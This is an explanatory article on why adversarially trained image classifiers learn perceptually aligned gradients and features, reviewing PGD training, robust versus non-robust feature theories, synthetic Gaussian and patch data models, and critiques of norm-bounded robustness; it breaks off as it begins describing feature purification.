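# Why adversarially trained image networks learn features people can see, and how far synthetic-data models explain it

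## What adversarial training does, and what people see in the resulting networks

Adversarial training is a way of training neural networks so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter the output. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture's pixel values and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The original aim was security, but the method has a side effect. When researchers draw the patterns that such a network responds to, people can often recognise them as stripes, limbs or whole animals. Patterns drawn in the same way from an ordinary network mostly look like noise. Many of the competing explanations rest on artificial data whose true features researchers know in advance. It is still unclear how far these explanations hold for networks trained on photographs.

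### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Adversarial training addresses a weakness that became known in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would switch the network's answer. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% of the answers correct, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correct.

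A defence needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit, measured in a stated norm, is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews the usual norms, two of which matter here. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker choose between a faint change everywhere and a strong change in a few places. For instance, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these range from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a shift of about 0.008 in all of them, or a change from fully dark to fully bright in nine of them.

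Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of the defence as one optimisation problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training, and the resulting network is called standard. A network trained with a positive ε is called robust.

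For a deep network no formula gives the worst δ. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. It gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest.
3. Take a step of fixed size α. Under ℓ∞, add α to a pixel where its gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative. Under ℓ2, move a distance α along the gradient itself.
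4. If the step has left the budget, return to the nearest allowed point. Under ℓ∞, this clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Under ℓ2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a set number of steps, then update the network's weights on the altered image, paired with its correct label.

The weights change with every update, so the search has to run again for each new batch of images. The search could in principle miss the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, though it doesn't rule out an isolated higher peak.

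Their 2017 results also show that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a network against attacks of seven steps of size 2, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. This network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

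### A linear classifier as a worked example

One can solve the inner problem by hand for a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. Changing the image x by δ changes the score by w·δ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Pixel i adds ε|wᵢ| to w·δ, and the total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the ℓ1 norm) is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this bound by pointing δ along w with length ε.

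Suppose a linear classifier gives three pixels the weights (3, −4, 0), and ε = 0.1. The worst ℓ∞ change is (0.1, −0.1, 0), which moves the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or ε times the weights' ℓ1 norm of 7. The worst ℓ2 change is (0.06, −0.08, 0), which moves the score by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, or ε times their ℓ2 norm of 5. Both attacks leave the third pixel unchanged because its weight is zero.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel's weight has size 0.1, the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 78.4 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 moves the score by 19.6. If each pixel instead shifts up or down by 0.25 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.7, which is 28 times less, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

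Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for the ℓ∞ case and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also showed that the attack reduces every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the margin is the classifier's score, signed so that it is positive when the classification is correct. Adversarial training of such a model is therefore ordinary training with every margin reduced by that amount. By the same reasoning, the ℓ2 version reduces them by ε‖w‖₂. Both versions penalize large weights, and the penalty grows with ε.

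The vector w has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. It is also the classifier's input gradient, the derivative of a class output with respect to each pixel. In a deep network the input gradient varies from image to image, but for small changes to the input it has the same role as w, and the worst change in the output is roughly ε times the gradient's ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. Adversarial training therefore reduces the size of the gradient near the training images. This derivation does not determine what the gradient looks like.

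How a perturbation looks also depends on how the attack computes it. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a person could not readily see how the worst-case change to their digit images related to 3s and 7s. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) attributes this partly to the ℓ∞ attack, which keeps only the sign of each weight and so makes tiny weights look as strong as large ones. An attack along the actual gradient, scaled by its ℓ2 length, produced nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

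### Four observations under one name

Researchers say a network has "perceptual alignment" when its input gradients or features look like meaningful image content to people. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) criticizes earlier papers for using the term for different things, and separates three phenomena that concern gradients. The term also covers a fourth, which concerns the features inside the network.

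**Input gradients that trace objects.** Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed the gradient of the loss at individual images and displayed it after only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The images were handwritten digits and photographs from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. In robust networks the gradients followed edges and other visible features of the pictured object, while in standard networks they showed no coherent pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained digit network were "more localized and interpretable". Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised the size of the input gradient directly and also obtained gradients closer to human perception. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018)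 likewise reports that an ℓ2 penalty on input gradients improved both their legibility and the network's resistance to attack.

**Recognisable images made by following the gradient.** An image can be changed step by step to raise its score for a class, with a much larger total change than training allowed. Tsipras and colleagues found that images altered this way using robust networks could often pass for members of another class, while those from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) shows the same contrast at an ℓ2 distance of 40, on images with values between 0 and 1. It reports class-like images both from an adversarially trained network and from one made robust by averaging its output over random noise. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues based a simple method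 of image synthesis on this effect. The finding is stronger than that of legible gradients. A gradient might outline the dog in a photograph simply because changes there affect the score most, and following successive gradients could still fail to produce a dog in an image that had none.

**Sharper averaged gradients.** Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, left the network as it was. They added random noise to an image many times, computed the input gradient for each noisy copy and averaged the results:

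averaged gradient at x = (1/n) · Σ gradient at (x + noise)

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked best on a standard ImageNet classifier, and using more than about 50 noisy copies helped little. The averaged maps were visibly cleaner than single gradients. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that a standard network's gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical, so averaging removes meaningless local variation. The method is related to robustness because averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the network's averaged output. The cleaner map therefore belongs to a smoothed version of the network, which small changes to the image affect less. Adding noise during training also sharpened the maps, and combining the two techniques gave the best results. These comparisons were made by eye, since no correct map exists to measure against.

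**Recognisable features and inverted representations.** *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) defines the representation R(x) of an image as the list of activations in the layer just before the class scores. Its main robust network was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on a version of ImageNet that merges similar classes into nine groups. This network classified 92.4% of unaltered images and 81.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for its standard counterpart.

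Their inversion experiment starts with a source image and a target image and changes the source until its representation matches the target's:

minimise over δ: ‖R(source + δ) − R(target)‖₂

With the standard network, the final image still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the final image resembled the target. This held for different starting images, for pure noise, and for targets from classes that were not in the training data. Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. The standard network's representation matched the target's within a short distance, while the robust network's came close only at distances much larger than the largest change allowed in its training. Training against small changes had therefore also altered how the network responded to much larger ones.

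In their other main experiment, feature visualisation, Engstrom and colleagues picked one entry of the representation and changed an image to make that entry as large as possible. The results looked meaningless or abstract in the standard network, but in the robust network a given entry produced the same recognisable content from different starting points. That content also appeared in the test photographs that activated the entry most. Stopping the process early added a single feature, such as stripes or red limbs, to an otherwise intact picture. Earlier work on visualisation had produced legible pictures by adding rules about what natural images look like, which made it hard to tell how much came from the network and how much from the rules. Engstrom and colleagues used no such rules. Their evidence is mostly pictures, many from randomly chosen images and entries, and they judged the resemblance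 themselves.

An explanation of one observation may not explain the others. For example, a class score combines many internal features, so its gradient could look clean even if each individual feature looked jumbled.

Standard networks also differ less sharply from adversarially trained ones than the pictures suggest. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the adversarial changes computed from several networks brought out recognisable shapes, including a frog. Standard networks may therefore respond partly to the same visible content, but with patterns specific to each network obscuring it.

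### Why the result is surprising, and why researchers turn to synthetic data

The min-max objective contains images, labels, a loss and a norm. No term in it rewards a gradient for resembling anything.

Human perception arguably enters through the budget, because people do not notice small pixel changes and researchers choose the budget with this in mind. Engstrom and colleagues argue on these grounds that robust training amounts to a prior, an assumption built in beforehand, which pushes the network towards features like those that people use. The argument has some force, but being insensitive to tiny changes, as people are, is a weak constraint because it limits how strongly a network responds to patterns without determining which patterns it responds to.

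Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves both norms unchanged. A linear classifier trained on the rearranged images would solve an equivalent problem and become just as robust, but its weights would look like static. The arrangement people recognise must therefore come from the images themselves and, in convolutional networks, perhaps also from a design that processes neighbouring pixels together. An explanation must still account for why robust training brings out this arrangement when ordinary training on the same images, with the same design, mostly does not.

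The relation also seems to hold in reverse. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that they became significantly more robust. This would be unexpected if aligned gradients were merely a by-product of the attack procedure.

Photographs are poorly suited to settling the matter because nobody has a list of the true features in a photograph. A researcher can see that a robust network's gradient resembles a dog, but has no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers also can't easily add or remove a feature to see what happens. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) met this obstacle in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* when they tried to separate the features of real datasets. They could not manipulate the features directly, so they had to use a network that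 was already robust.

In a synthetic data model, the true features are known vectors, because the researcher writes the formula that generates the inputs and labels. The formula might produce two overlapping Gaussian clouds, or one reliable coordinate among many weak ones, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. The researcher can then measure the angle between a trained network's weights and the true features, and in simple cases prove where training will end. But the researcher also decides what counts as a feature, so a theorem about such data explains image networks only as far as photographs share the assumed structure.

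The explanations fall into four families:

- Robust training selects predictive patterns that survive small changes, and people rely on such patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues gave this view its best-known form.
- Robust training cleans up the network's internal features, either by removing small mixtures of unrelated patterns from each neuron or by reducing the overlap between features that share the same neurons.
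- Robust networks respond less to changes that lead away from realistic images than to changes among them, so their gradients point along directions in which real images vary. Srinivas and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023.
- A robust classifier implicitly contains a model of how probable different images are, and its gradients lead towards more probable images of a class.

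## The view that robust training selects the predictive patterns people also use

Tsipras and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2018, and Ilyas and colleagues developed it in 2019. Both groups worked at MIT and shared several members, including Mądry. In their account, ordinary training selects patterns only by how well they predict the label. Photographs of dogs contain ears and tails, and perhaps also faint regularities that nobody notices but that are more common in dog photographs than in others. An ordinary network uses all of these because they all raise its accuracy. An attacker limited to small changes can't erase the ears but can erase or even reverse a faint regularity. Adversarial training therefore makes faint regularities useless, and the network has to rely on the patterns that remain. If people rely on the same patterns, the network's gradients and features will look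 like image content.

This account also explains findings unrelated to how gradients look. Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images because they don't use some patterns that predict the label. An adversarial change computed for one network often fools another, as expected if both learned the same faint regularities. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

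The supporting theorems concern which patterns survive an attack. The explanation also depends on the premise that people see the surviving patterns, which the theorems do not establish.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, each feature has two scores:

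usefulness of f = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness of f = E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label. Its robust usefulness is that correlation after an attacker has changed every input to reduce it as much as the budget allows. A feature is ρ-useful if its usefulness is at least ρ, for some positive ρ, and γ-robustly useful, or simply robust, if its robust usefulness is at least γ, for some positive γ. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on unaltered data, but the attacker can make the correlation negative.

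For a linear feature f(x) = w·x + b, the earlier calculation for linear classifiers shows that a worst-case ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, so robust usefulness equals usefulness minus ε‖w‖₁. The same feature can therefore be robust under a small attack budget and non-robust under a larger one. The definition does not refer to human perception.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers a case that the selection argument leaves out. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a feature can be the sum of a useful, robust pattern and a useless one that an attacker can easily manipulate. The sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature, but robust training could remove the useless part and keep the rest. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such sums can't account for their results, because networks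 they trained on adversarially altered and relabelled images still classified ordinary test images well.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a data model in which robust and non-robust features occur side by side. Each input consists of one strong feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

- The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
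- Each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, because its mean is tiny compared with its noise.

Averaging the weak features gives a much more reliable predictor. The average still has a mean of 0.03y, but the noise largely cancels, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. In general, the sign is correct more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. Training only for accuracy therefore favors classifiers that use the average.

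An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite label, and their average predicts the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The change is only 6% of the standard deviation of each weak feature's noise. It can't reverse the strong feature, whose value is always −1 or +1.

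| | Correct on unaltered data | Correct under attack | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Tsipras and colleagues then prove a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier, including nonlinear ones. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs from this distribution is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most (p/(1 − p))·δ against an ℓ∞ attacker whose budget is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is right on at least 99% of unaltered inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone.

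The factor of 19 comes from an ambiguity that the attacker creates. When the attacker alters an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features now point to −1. An unaltered input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature has the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell the two apart, and if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other. Unaltered inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong about at most a fifth of them, so it can be right about only a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. If the classifier made its errors on other unaltered inputs instead, it would gain less accuracy on attacked inputs.

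This theorem limits what any classifier can achieve, but it does not establish which classifier training will find. Tsipras and colleagues address that in a second theorem, about linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. It requires p to be at most 0.975 and η to be at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 when d = 10,000, so the value of 0.03 used above is slightly too small. Under these conditions, ordinary training produces a classifier with a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and the resulting classifier has an accuracy of p both without an attack and under any attack with a budget below 1.

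The reason is again the penalty ε‖w‖₁. A positive weight w on a weak feature adds ηw to the average margin, but an attacker with a budget of 2η removes 2ηw, so the weight lowers the average margin under attack. With the numbers above, the same weight on the strong feature adds 0.9w, and the attacker removes only 0.06w.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. The calculation suggests that a pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. Consistent with this, with ε set to 0.2, the adversarially trained classifier ignored pixels below a certain correlation, while the ordinary one used even very weakly correlated pixels. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test digits from about 15% to about 75%. Ordinary training on just a few of the most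 strongly correlated pixels made the classifier even more robust, so the researchers could select the useful features themselves without adversarial training. They could not select pixels this way for photographs, because a feature such as a dog's ear spans many pixels.

### Two Gaussian clouds and the direction of the gradient

A theory of visible gradients also has to explain where the gradient points. Ilyas and colleagues address this with a model where inputs of class +1 come from a Gaussian centred at μ and inputs of class −1 come from a Gaussian centred at −μ. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies an input x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. This classifier is linear, so its input gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ everywhere, while the line between the class means runs along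 μ.

In coordinates that make Σ diagonal, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of μ by the variance in that direction. A direction in which the inputs hardly vary gets a large weight, even if the classes lie only slightly apart along it. This makes statistical sense, because a small difference is easier to detect where there is little noise. But the attacker measures changes by Euclidean length, and a short step in such a direction can move an input into the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, this vulnerability is lowest when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

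Under adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, the learner still finds the true mean μ, but its estimate of the shape becomes

Σ_robust = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. Without an attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ. As the budget grows, the term (1/λ)·I adds the same amount of variance in every direction, which makes the most difference where the true variance is small. The learned variances become more alike, so dividing by them distorts μ less, and the gradient turns towards the line between the means. The derivation uses a slightly relaxed attacker, whose changes have the permitted length on average. The difference from the original problem vanishes as the number of dimensions grows.

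In one example, the means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The coordinates are equally informative because each mean lies one standard deviation from zero in both. The ordinary gradient points along (1, 10), at an angle of 79° to the line between the means. At λ = 10, which corresponds to changes with a typical length of 0.29, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.14, so the gradient points along (0.84, 0.73) and the angle falls to 35°. At λ = 1 the angle is 8°. Accuracy on unaltered data falls from 92% to 86% at λ = 10 because the classifier makes less use of the second coordinate.

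The general theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It shows only that the largest possible angle, over all positions of the means, is smaller for the robust classifier. In two dimensions robust training never increases the angle, but in higher dimensions it can for particular means.

The result also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Ilyas and colleagues write that the gradients of robust models "align better with the adversary's metric". Here that metric is Euclidean, and an attacker using a different one would change the gradient's direction.

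The model also fits photographs poorly because its gradient is the same for every input, whereas the gradients of robust image networks trace the object in each picture. The line between class means is probably not what people recognise in those gradients. The difference between an average 3 and an average 7 is a legible shape, but dogs appear in so many positions and sizes that their average is a blur. The model therefore explains why robust training removes one kind of distortion from a gradient, but not why a dog is visible in the result.

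### A robustified copy of CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the selection idea on photographs by trying to build a training set in which only robust features predict the label. If vulnerability comes from the features in the data, ordinary training on such a set should produce a robust network.

They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, then used it to apply the inversion procedure described earlier to every training image. Each inversion started from another training image picked at random and took 1,000 gradient steps. They gave each result the label of the image whose representation it matched. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so whatever remained of it could not help a network predict the label.

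As a control, they built a second set with the representation of an ordinary network, and they repeated both constructions with random noise as the starting point. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
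| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images made from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control images made from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Networks trained on the robustified images, without any attacks during training, still classified about 48% of test images correctly under the weaker attack. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered this figure by at most two percentage points. The result was the same for networks with a different design from the one used to make the images, so the images do not merely encode that network's weights. This is good evidence that vulnerability to attack depends on the training data and not only on the training procedure.

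The control images mostly resemble the random photographs they started from, so their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of unaltered test images correctly. Ordinary networks can evidently do well with patterns that people don't notice, as the selection view requires.

Only part of the robustness carried over, since adversarial training on the original images gave 82.5% accuracy under the weaker attack. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two drops in their network's accuracy under attack. It fell from 77% on the robustified images used for training to 62% on new images made in the same way, and fell further on ordinary photographs.

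A more basic limit is that the experiment defines robust features as whatever an adversarially trained network represents. The robustified dataset could result whether adversarial training selected those features from a larger set or changed how the network represents them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, also constructed adversarial examples that are only defects of the classifier, so useful features don't explain every adversarial example.

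### How gradient descent comes to favour one kind of feature

The models of Tsipras, Ilyas and their colleagues describe the best classifier for a given objective. But a deep network reaches its weights through many small updates, and several very different sets of weights may fit the training data equally well. Li and Li (2024) track these updates in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*.

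Their inputs consist of patches, which stand for small regions of an image. Every class has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust feature vector v, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each patch contains one of the two, plus random noise:

robust patch = α·u + noise

non-robust patch = β·v + noise

The robust feature u has strength α, which is much larger than the strength β of the non-robust feature v, and β is about as large as the noise. But non-robust patches are so much more numerous that the sum of β^τ over them is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust patches, for some power τ that Li and Li take to be at least 3. They compare the robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the non-robust ones to texture that blends into the background. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is about the size of β, so the attacker can erase v but not u.

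In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness reduces accuracy because the robust feature is sometimes wrong. In Li and Li's model, that feature is always right, so a network could rely on it alone and be both accurate and robust. A network could also rely on the non-robust feature alone and be accurate but fragile. Li and Li prove that both solutions exist and that the type of training determines which one the network learns. Their theorems cover a two-layer convolutional network and hold with high probability when the patches have enough dimensions.

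With ordinary training, the network fits the training data, and its error on new data is close to zero. It can classify almost every input from the non-robust features alone. Replacing v with the non-robust feature of another class makes it fail on nearly every input, and computing this change requires no knowledge of the network. With adversarial training, the network learns to classify from the robust features alone, and its error stays close to zero even under the worst allowed change.

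The proof tracks two numbers for each filter, the small set of weights that the network applies to every patch. The weights are approximately A·u + B·v, where A and B start out small and random. The network's activation function is roughly cubic for small values, so early in ordinary training

growth of A ∝ A² · (sum of α³ over robust patches)

growth of B ∝ B² · (sum of β³ over non-robust patches)

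A and B each grow faster as they get larger, so a moderate advantage is enough for one to far outgrow the other. The second sum is larger by assumption, so B outgrows A. The network soon classifies the training data correctly, the loss approaches zero, and the updates become tiny before A has grown much.

Adversarial training begins the same way. The attack in this model takes a single gradient step, and the gradient is tiny while the weights are small, so early attacks do little. As B grows, the attack becomes stronger, until it removes v almost completely from the non-robust patches and B stops growing. The attack can remove only a fraction ε/α of the robust feature, so A keeps growing and ends up much larger than B.

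Li and Li showed these two phases in a simulation. Each input had 16 patches, one robust with α = 2 and 15 non-robust with β = 1, and the budget was 1.2. The sums of cubes are 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Under ordinary training, the non-robust feature dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network at first learned mainly the non-robust feature and reached perfect accuracy on unaltered test data, while its accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Near epoch 150, the non-robust feature's growth slowed sharply, and the robust feature and the accuracy under attack began to rise.

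The outcome of ordinary training depends on the assumed number of non-robust patches. With seven instead of 15, the growth rule would give sums of 8 for the robust feature and 7 for the non-robust one, so the robust feature would have the advantage even without an attack. Whether photographs contain enough weak patterns to give non-robust features the advantage is an empirical question, although Li and Li report similar learning curves on three image datasets. They list deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as open extensions of the theory.

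Making the features perpendicular also limits what the model can explain. Detecting one feature never interferes with detecting another, so robust training has no overlap to reduce and can mainly change which features the network selects. Li and Li also assume that people can see u, and they build this in by making u strong compared with the noise.

### From robust patterns to visible ones

The link to perception depends on the premise that the patterns that remain predictive under perturbations within a norm budget are the ones people see. Tsipras and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that researchers choose the budget to cover changes people do not notice.

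If an attacker can erase a pattern without anyone noticing, people were not using that pattern, and a network that drops it becomes more like them. But it doesn't follow that people see every pattern that remains. Suppose all dog photographs carried a fine checkerboard that made alternate pixel values 0.05 higher or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all cat photographs carried its inverse. A viewer might take it for slight graininess. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, could weaken the checkerboard but not erase it. Across an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these small changes add up to an ℓ2 length of 19.4, more than six times the budget of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on their ImageNet photographs. The checkerboard would thus be a robust feature under both norms.

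Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, about the same as the checkerboard. Random noise of that size doesn't change the picture's subject, so an ℓ2 norm can't distinguish a change of subject from a change in graininess. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had one could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

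They also tested the premise on handwritten digits by looking for changes that stay within the budget but alter what people see. For each of 100 test digits, an automatic method found the closest digit of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to construct the altered image. They also made some alterations by hand. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of the digits and the manual one for 88%.

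Tramèr and colleagues then showed these images to a network mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test digits correctly under any change within the budget of 0.4. The network agreed with the human labellers on only 60% of the automatically altered images and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The guarantee caused the failure, because it prevented the network from changing its answer when the digit changed. The more robust a network was, the more often it disagreed with people on these images. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on them than undefended networks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same kind of failure a year earlier.

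The premise therefore fails on digits, because robust training with a large budget removes patterns that people use and keeps some that they don't. Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind "overly-robust" features. These predict the labels in a standard dataset but not the labels people would give to a wider range of images.

These results do not carry over directly to photographs. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 lets an attacker turn black and white pixels almost the same grey, while budgets on photographs are usually far smaller. Swapping the goldfinch for a pineapple took a change more than six times as large as an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs too, once researchers can train networks that withstand much larger changes. At the budgets used when they wrote, robust training probably removed little that people use to classify photographs.

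Ilyas and colleagues call robustness a matter of a "human-selected notion of similarity" and never claimed that a norm captures perception. They conclude that researchers will have to build human priors into training explicitly to get interpretable models. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that norm-bounded changes are only a very small part of the changes a network should withstand. They add that they care about how well networks align with people, and that other kinds of predictive but incomprehensible features would support their thesis.

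That is a reasonable defence of their claim about adversarial examples, which is that ordinary networks use predictive patterns people can't see. It helps less with perceptual alignment, because choosing a norm and a value of ε does not determine what a gradient looks like.

The premise holds on photographs only if the budget leaves intact the patterns that people use, as small budgets probably do. Faint patterns spread across the image, like the checkerboard, would also have to be rare or predict the label poorly. No theorem guarantees this, and testing it would require a list of the predictive patterns in photographs and evidence about which ones people notice.

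Even then, selection would explain only which patterns a robust network responds to. The picture a researcher sees also depends on how the network represents those patterns. A neuron could detect a dog's ears reliably and still have a faint, useless pattern mixed into its weights, as in Goh's example. Its gradient would then show the ears overlaid with noise.

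## The view that robust training removes unwanted mixtures from each neuron

Goh's example leaves open whether training produces neurons that combine a robust pattern with a fragile one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that it does for one kind of synthetic data. After ordinary training, many neurons respond strongly to one true feature and very weakly to almost all the others. Adversarial training then removes most of the weak responses and keeps the strong one. If image networks behave the same way, a robust network's features look clearer because its neurons have lost most of these weak responses.

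### Inputs made of a few patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li build each input from a dictionary, a fixed set of d patterns M₁ to M_d:

x = Mz + noise = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise

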